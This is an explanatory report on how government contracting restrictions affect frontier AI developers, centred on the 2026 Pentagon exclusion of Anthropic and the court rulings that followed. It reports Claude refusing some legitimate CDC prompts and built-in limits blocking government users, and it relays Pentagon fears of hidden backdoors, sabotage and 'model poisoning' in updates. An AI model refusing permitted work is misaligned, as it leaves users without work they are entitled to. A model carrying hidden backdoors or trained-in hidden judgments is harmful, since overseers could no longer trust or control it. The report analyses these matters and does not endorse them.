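# How government contracting restrictions affect frontier AI developers' revenue, capital and conduct

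## How governments buy AI and why its developers depend on investors

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Governments regulate these companies and also buy their models for office work, programming, intelligence analysis and military planning. A contracting restriction is any government measure that limits who may sell to it, or on what terms. It can be as limited as a contract clause or as broad as an exclusion, which bars a supplier or its product from some or all government contracts. The US government imposed an exclusion on Anthropic in 2026, after a dispute over military uses of the company's Claude models. A restriction's effect on a developer depends on how the government was buying the developer's models beforehand and where the rest of the developer's money comes from.

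### Routes into government

A model can reach a government user by four routes. One is a direct contract between the agency and the developer, which was still unusual among civilian agencies in 2025. That November, the search company Perplexity became the first AI platform to sign directly with the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

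Most civilian sales went through a reseller, a company that already holds government contracts and adds the developer's product to its list. The largest of these resellers is Carahsoft. When the Department of Health and Human Services became the first agency to take up a discounted ChatGPT offer, Carahsoft supplied the contract, while OpenAI trained the staff and supported the product.

An agency that already rents computing power from a cloud company can also use an AI model through that service. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that agencies building their own tools can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

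The last route is embedding, in which a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract with an agency) builds the model into its own product. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described models running inside the Maven Smart System and Advana, two of the military's data platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense contractors also create products with Claude's help "to various degrees" and sell them to the government, so a model may have shaped a product without being in it.

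Government agencies used Anthropic's models through other companies before Anthropic had a direct agreement. The court found that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partners' platforms since March 2025. The direct agreement followed in July. Canceling only that agreement would therefore leave most of the government's use of Claude in place. To stop all of it, an order would also have to bind cloud companies, resellers and contractors with which the government has no dispute.

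However an agency buys a model, the model needs permission to handle government data. Cloud services mainly get this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews a service so that many agencies can rely on the result, and rates it Low, Moderate or High according to the damage a breach could do. The Pentagon has its own scale of Impact Levels. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for FedRAMP High work and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Classified projects also require a facility clearance. Anthropic obtained one at Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting.

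Each of these permissions covers a product in a particular setting, and a developer may hold several at once. As of October 2026, Anthropic had FedRAMP High authorization for Claude on both Bedrock and Vertex AI, but Impact Level 4 and 5 authorization only for selected models on Bedrock, and its Claude Enterprise product was still waiting for a Moderate rating. Young companies rely on older ones partly because the process is slow. FedScoop noted in *Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies* that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had generally partnered with firms that had already been through FedRAMP. A rating is also weaker evidence of security than it sounds because, as ProPublica pointed out, the companies being assessed pay the outside assessors. GSA responded that the program now has stronger oversight.

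### The agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a type that frees the Pentagon from most ordinary procurement rules. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon has since expanded its group of suppliers, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren complained to the Secretary of Defense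 that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of these agreements.

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, but it does not commit the government to spending any of that money. An obligation is the amount an agency has legally bound itself to pay, and it can be much smaller. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* put obligated federal AI money at $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, against potential contract values of $4.6 billion and $91.8 billion. Obligations thus fell from about 15% of potential value to about 8%. Even specialists confuse the two. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports $90 billion of Pentagon AI contract "spending", which must be potential value, because all agencies together had obligated less than a tenth of that.

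The most repeated figure about Anthropic calls for the same caution. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, relayed an estimate that the Pentagon contract, at about $200 million, came to roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue. That estimate compares the most the contract could pay over two years with one year's revenue. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly over the two years, the share would have been about half a percent.

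The civilian agreements of that summer brought in even less. Under its OneGov program, GSA negotiates one price for all federal agencies. GSA (2025) announced the first deal with a frontier developer, OpenAI, on 6 August. Six days later it announced the same price for Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. It added Google at a lower price on 21 August and xAI at a still lower one on 25 September. The last column below gives the terms listed in late November 2026 on *Buy SI*, GSA's purchasing page for AI.

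| Developer | Product | Price per agency, 2025 | Length of offer | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
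| xAI | Grok | $0.42 | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |

GSA's catalogue had previously listed ChatGPT Enterprise at $191 per user per year. In *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and now paid $1. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools for a total of roughly $120 if each order cost $1.

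### Why a company would sell for a dollar

The companies gave public-spirited reasons. In *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025), Anthropic spoke of removing cost barriers so that federal workers could use what the private sector already had. GSA gave a more practical reason, that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition.

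Outsiders saw the nominal prices as a sales strategy. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argued that a nominal price makes a deal look exciting and safe while the real costs "arrive later". FedScoop reported the main argument in *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Staff build their projects and habits around one tool, switching becomes a nuisance, and the agency has lost its bargaining power by the time the price goes up. Mike Horton, former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, feared that the price would go from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute" once agencies had built their workflows on a product. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, was less worried. She said agencies would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if they bought licenses at full price, and that a deal is good if the buyer gets something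 it needs for less than it was willing to pay.

The companies also had more immediate reasons to charge so little. People familiar with the offers told FedScoop that the low prices seemed meant to hurry officials into approving the tools. The deals also followed months of technology executives courting the Trump White House, and a company seeking its favor may value goodwill more than license fees.

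The renewals of autumn 2026 partly support the commercial reading. OpenAI and then Anthropic moved from a flat one-dollar price to charging per token, the unit of text in which developers meter use. The terms are much more lenient than Horton feared, with large discounts and no minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without paying a penalty. It is not yet clear from the renewals whether an agency would actually leave, which is Tillipman's question. The renewals also expose agencies to a new risk. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cited analysts who warn that usage charges are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill.

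The change to usage pricing also means that an excluded developer loses income as soon as agencies stop using its products. Under the dollar deals, exclusion took away almost no current income, but the developer lost the chance for agencies to get used to its products and pay for them later.

### Outside capital

Sales to governments and other customers have not covered the young developers' costs. A developer pays for chips, electricity and researchers long before the resulting model earns anything, and has to start paying for the next model while it is still finding customers for the current one. Google can meet these costs with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic started without other businesses, and have sold shares to investors in repeated funding rounds. When the dispute with the Pentagon broke out, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.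 Mathews counted roughly 270 investors in the company besides the largest ones. Amazon, one of the largest, also sells Claude to government agencies through Bedrock.

Run-rate revenue and post-money valuation are common measures in this kind of financing. Run-rate revenue is one month's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in $10 million last month has run-rate revenue of $120 million. This figure suits a fast-growing business better than last year's accounts would, but it is a projection based on the assumption that no customer leaves. Post-money valuation is the company's value including new investment. If investors agree that the company is worth $450 million and put in $50 million of new money, its post-money valuation is $500 million and the new investors own a tenth of it. The valuation extends the price they paid for that tenth to the whole company.

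If a customer worth $1 million a month leaves before the deal closes, run-rate revenue drops to $108 million. If investors keep the same ratio of value to revenue, the post-money valuation drops to $450 million, and the owners must give up 11.1% of the company instead of 10% to raise the same $50 million. This loss is modest, but it grows if investors take the departure as a sign that others will follow, because they then apply a lower ratio to the lower revenue. It disappears if they regard the customer as a special case. A government contract worth half a percent of revenue can therefore matter a good deal or hardly at all to a company's funding, depending on whether investors expect other customers to leave too.

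### Buyer and regulator

A government acting as a buyer chooses its suppliers and bargains over terms. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the business and keep selling to everyone else. For example, a developer that never seeks FedRAMP authorization gives up only federal cloud work. A government acting as a regulator issues commands that bind a company whoever its customers are. In the United States, the government needs a law that authorizes the command, and the company can usually demand a hearing or go to court.

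Some measures fall between the two. The clearest case is the contractor ban, which orders companies that sell to the government to stop dealing with an excluded supplier. As a buyer, the government has reason to care what its contractors use, since a model embedded in a weapons-planning tool affects the military whoever bought it. But a ban that also covers a contractor's payroll software restricts dealings in which the government buys nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction in one of two conflicting rulings on the exclusion of Anthropic. It accepted that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but held the broader measures unlawful, including a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

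Restrictions of either kind can affect a developer's revenue, capital and conduct. The developer can lose the government's own payments and also business from customers whom the restriction does not legally bind but who prefer to avoid the developer, an effect called spillover. Restrictions can also change how much investors will put in and at what price, even before any sale is lost, because investors trade on expectations. Conduct is how the developer responds, such as by dropping its limits on military use, changing its product or withdrawing from public debate. It is often what the government wanted to change, and it is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because the company that changes its behavior may be a rival that was never restricted.

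## The Anthropic dispute, from contract talks to court rulings

The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with "various military operations" for well over a year before it objected to Anthropic's terms, according to an order by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic states in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the same court in April, that it has never supplied a model to any customer without usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid using the model for certain purposes.

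Anthropic's restrictions on military customers were looser than those on the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company its Top Secret clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

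Claude also has limits from its training that apply wherever it runs. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The appeals court later noted that built-in restrictions had blocked government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic trained Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version, differently, partly so that it would not refuse to handle classified material. Anthropic testified, without contradiction, that its government customers had otherwise reported only good performance from Claude.

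### Talks over "any lawful use"

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering AI models to its staff. The Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's policy. The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

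Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. A better model might one day resolve that objection. His objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, was mainly about rights. He argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans, so a surveillance program could be legal and still go far beyond what they had in mind. He also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

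Amodei dealt mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not add its own prohibitions.

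On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's request general policy, instructing officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memorandum included a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic now needed an exception to a Pentagon-wide rule, which was more to ask for than a concession in one negotiation. On 15 January Amodei wrote to Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

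The two sides also argued in public. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. He and Michael stayed polite in private, and both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press.

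### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. The fullest account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

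Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude that supplier. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The first threat implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep, while the second implies that the military cannot do without it. Both still made sense as bargaining threats, since either measure would have harmed Anthropic for refusing.

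Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely, and that in a few cases AI could damage democratic values.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies that needed to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful meanwhile. A little over an hour later Hegseth, who like Trump cited no law, posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added the contractor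 ban, which covered "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He too expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency in charge of the nuclear weapons stockpile sent the company stop-work orders the following week.

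### Two designations and a removal order

The formal documents came after the announcement. Michael finished a memorandum on the risk on 2 March. On 3 March, two other senior officials relied on it to recommend the designation, which Hegseth signed the same day under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a broader power to exclude suppliers.

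Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received notice of both designations. According to Anthropic, the Section 4713 notice gave no factual basis, and the company first saw the supporting documents on 19 March, when it was already in court.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the military to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The district court dates this order to 5 March. Anthropic dates it to 6 March, as does Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. Either way, the deadline fell at the beginning of September. The Pentagon missed it for at least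 some classified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified uses off Claude by October.

Accounts differ on what happened to the two-year agreement, which was capped at $200 million. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that the Pentagon had canceled it. In the California case, government lawyers later argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The judge attributed this to her own injunction.

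### The Pentagon's reasons

The government's written case consists almost entirely of Michael's four-page memorandum. It first argues that an AI model is a "black box" whose behavior its user cannot fully inspect, so the user depends on whoever trained it. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that it might also "drift", or get worse as the company introduced new data.

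The same could be said of any developer, and the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Michael's case against Anthropic in particular rested on its conduct. In his account, the talks began as a manageable business negotiation. The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further when the company used the talks for its own publicity and became hostile in the press. Finally, he said, it rose because the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in an active military operation, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use.

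Michael explained two of these charges more fully once the lawsuits had begun. He said the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denies that it wanted a part in operational decisions. The two accounts may describe the same offer. Anthropic would have seen a way of getting exceptions as loosening its restrictions, but a commander would have had to wait for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation, which the Pentagon understandably found unacceptable.

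The charge about the military operation is weaker. It rests on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

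The government also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the district court that access to a model already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Their remaining fear was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a new version before delivering it.

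This version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train its models to follow certain values and the Pentagon will want newer models. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before they use it, and Michael does not explain in his memorandum why the tests would miss such a change.

The Pentagon also has an argument that does not involve sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His point holds even if Anthropic is honest, because officers planning an operation need to know beforehand what their tools will do. This is a good reason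 to buy from another supplier, but it is less clear whether it also justifies branding the company a security risk.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has never disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. It objects to the designation, which it considers a punishment for its public statements, imposed without a hearing. It argues that Congress wrote the law for hostile actors such as Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence. It also contends that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

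Anthropic also relies on what happens to Claude after delivery, and its evidence on this was strong enough that the government gave up the point. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model also does not change by itself. A new version has to replace it completely, after the government runs its own tests. This answers the charge in the original memorandum, but it does less to answer the fear of a poisoned update, because the poisoning would happen before delivery.

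The government's behavior supports Anthropic's position that the threat was not urgent. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for more than a year, it wanted to keep using Claude for another six months, and its chief negotiator was still hoping for a deal the day after the designation. An official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to plan such a slow departure. But the Pentagon might also have planned the delay because it depended on Claude and had no replacement ready, even if it distrusted the company.

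As evidence of hostility, the government later cited a message Amodei sent his staff on 27 February, after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The message was hostile, but it became public only on 4 March, so it cannot have influenced the decision Hegseth signed on 3 March.

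### The rulings

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the two laws provide different routes for a challenge. It took the Section 4713 designation directly to the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban in the California district court. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's litigation database, gives the dates for the D.C. Circuit case.

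| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Preliminary injunction against the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refusal to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | California district court | Judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Ruling for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
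| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic's petition for a rehearing |

The March injunction restored the situation that existed before the posts of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Because the D.C. Circuit left the Section 4713 designation in force, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon work despite its victory in California.

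Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking the company's help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to press reports around that time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use Mythos.

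The three appeals judges heard the case on 19 May. One of them, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She dissented in September. In California, Judge Rita Lin's judgment of 27 August was a partial victory for Anthropic. The government won on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and five agencies prevailed on one claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

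The August and September rulings conflict over the government's conduct, but both can be in force because they concern different designations. Under the August ruling, the Section 3252 designation and the contractor ban are unlawful. The Pentagon may still use Section 4713, under the September ruling, to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

In October, Anthropic petitioned either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive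 in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that prediction without a count of the similar petitions the court denied, and full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case.

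## Establishing what a restriction bars and whom it binds

The government acted against Anthropic through two social media posts, two designations and a removal memorandum. These covered different purchases, and not all of them could lawfully bind private companies. Any estimate of lost business therefore has to start from the legal text and establish who issued it, under what law, which purchases it covers, when it takes effect, and whether contractors have to follow it. Starting from the wrong document may lead someone to count every sale to a defense contractor as lost when the order covers only a few.

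### The available measures

US agencies have many ways to stop buying from a company, and most require no finding about national security. Anthropic listed the ordinary ones in its April brief to show what the Pentagon could have done instead. An agency can end a contract whenever this is "in the Government's interest" (termination for convenience). It can negotiate with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. It can also refuse a particular award by finding that a company is not "responsible", for instance because of poor business ethics. The table lists measures roughly from mildest to harshest.

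| Measure | Who decides | Notice to the supplier | What it bars | Effect on other contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing | Contracting officer | None beyond the contract's end date | Further purchases under one contract | None |
| Termination for convenience | Contracting officer | Written notice, no hearing | All or part of one contract | Only subcontractors on that contract |
| Stop-work order | Contracting officer | The written order itself | Work under one contract, normally for up to 90 days | Only subcontractors on that contract |
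| Suspension or debarment | An agency's debarring official | 30 days to respond, before a debarment but after a suspension | New contracts with all executive agencies, for a limited time | No new subcontracts above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf items |
| Section 3252 | Secretary of defense, army, navy or air force | None under the statute | Supply to national security systems | Subcontracts for those systems |
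| Section 4713 | Head of any executive agency | 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent | That agency's purchases of information technology, if they include supply-chain terms | Subcontracts under those purchases |
| Exclusion or removal order under the 2018 Act | One of three officials, on an interagency council's recommendation | 30 days to respond to the recommendation | New purchases, existing use, or both, in the official's part of government | Supply to those agencies and use on their contracts, through contract clauses |
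| Ban by statute | Congress | None beyond the public passage of the bill | Whatever the text names | Varies, and can include a contractor's own equipment |

The ranking is approximate. A debarment applies across the executive branch, so a company can lose more customers from it than from a Section 3252 designation, which covers only certain Pentagon systems. But a debarment requires a cause listed in the procurement rules, such as fraud, and normally ends within three years. The Section 3252 designation of Anthropic was permanent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

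Agencies can also combine the milder measures to affect more than one contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders and also told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used an Anthropic model. That instruction affected companies and laboratories that had no dispute with the government.

The type of contract matters too. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was an "other transaction", so the standard termination rules applied only as far as the two sides had written them into it.

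### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

The text of Section 3252 appears in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, and that of Section 4713 in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. Their definitions of supply-chain risk are similar, and the differences are in bold here:

- Under Section 3252, it is the danger that "**an adversary** may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise **subvert**" a **national security system**.
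- Under Section 4713, it is the danger that "**any person** may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, **extract data**, or otherwise **manipulate**" **information technology**, broadly defined.

Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" but does not define the term. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The California court rejected the designation made under this narrower term, "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit upheld the one made under the broader "any person", which plainly includes an American company. The broader wording changes only who can pose the risk, and the government must still point to a danger of sabotage, data theft or manipulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic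 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

The difference in the technology covered probably matters more for revenue. National security systems are those used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes, not routine payroll or personnel systems. Section 4713 covers information technology in general, including "cloud computing services of all types", so it can reach Claude even when a Pentagon clerk uses it to draft emails. Any agency head can use Section 4713, but only for that agency's own purchases, so Hegseth's determination under it did not stop the Department of Agriculture from buying Claude.

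Both powers also apply only to a "covered procurement". Broadly, this is a purchase in which the agency has made supply-chain risk part of the specifications, the scoring of bids or the contract's clauses. Section 4713 adds purchases in which the agency considers the risk when deciding whether a supplier is responsible. The Pentagon warns bidders in its standard *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022) that it may use Section 3252 and may consult secret intelligence about them and their suppliers. A purchase with no supply-chain terms is in principle outside both laws, even if it is for the same software. According to Anthropic, Hegseth used Section 4713 as broadly as these limits allow, taking every permitted action for all covered procurements and all of the company's products.

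Section 4713 gives the supplier more rights than Section 3252 does. An agency using Section 4713 must normally tell the company that it is considering an exclusion, give its reasons as far as security allows, and wait 30 days for a reply. If the agency head finds an urgent national security need, the agency can act first, but it must then give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable. Hegseth relied on this exception. Section 3252 requires notice only to committees of Congress, with an explanation of why milder measures would not work. The secretary may also withhold the reasons for an exclusion, in which case a losing bidder cannot challenge it through a bid protest.

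A reader also has to check the regulations that accompany a statute. Until December 2024, Section 3252 required a risk assessment by the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Congress then deleted that requirement, but the Pentagon's regulation still contained it when Hegseth designated Anthropic. Michael provided the assessment instead, and the district court held that this violated the regulation.

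### Earlier bans and whom they bound

Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act is the main precedent for a ban that extends into a contractor's own business. Congress aimed it at the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE and at several Chinese makers of surveillance cameras and radios. One part stops agencies from buying the equipment. The other part, which appears in a note to Title 41 of the U.S. Code, stops them from contracting with "an entity that uses" the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. A catering company with a federal contract may therefore have to replace the Huawei router in its head office, even if the router has nothing to do with the catering. The ban has exceptions, including one for equipment that can neither redirect user data nor give access to it.

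A later ban shows how much a restriction's reach can depend on a few words. In 2022 Congress prohibited agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese semiconductors, starting in December 2027. Its contractor provision applies to contracts "to procure or obtain" such products and does not mention companies that merely use them. Contractors do not have to replace chips already in their equipment when the ban begins. The caterer can therefore keep its computers under this law, although Section 889 may have required it to give up its router.

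The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, recommends exclusion orders under the 2018 Act, and Congress does not name the target. The supplier has 30 days to object. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, three officials can then issue orders, each for a different part of the government. The secretary of homeland security covers civilian agencies, the defense secretary covers the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence covers the intelligence agencies. The exclusion is government-wide only if all three act.

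The first public order was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The director of national intelligence issued it, as Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) confirms. The order took effect on 11 July 2025 but appeared on the government's public list only on 15 September. The official entry, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), also covers Acronis's affiliates and sets no end date. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the ban applied to contractors once they signed new contracts or agreed to changes in old ones. GSA removed Acronis from its online store the same month, so civilian agencies lost an easy way to buy the software almost a year before they were under an order of their own.

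The Department of Homeland Security signed that second order on 31 July 2026 and published it on 30 October. According to Wiley Rein's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), agencies had to stop buying Acronis products immediately and remove existing ones within 180 days of the signing, that is, by late January 2027. Their 60 days to request an exception ended a month before publication. For contractors, the order applies to civilian solicitations and contracts issued after publication, and to older ones only if the agency amends them.

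Contractors also have to look for such orders themselves. Wiley Rein's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025) notes that they must check the official list at least every three months. If they find that they supply an excluded product, or use one to perform a contract, they have about three days to report it.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* that federal scrutiny of Acronis's Russian ties had lasted through several administrations. Homeland Security's published reason for the order was that Acronis's tools have deep access to the systems they protect. Anthropic, by contrast, has no such access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and its designation came one day after Michael's memorandum.

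The US bans on Chinese AI models are less uniform. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state government devices. Other agencies and states followed. Rules like these apply to government staff and equipment, so a contractor can still use DeepSeek on its own computers. The defense authorization act for 2026 later required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

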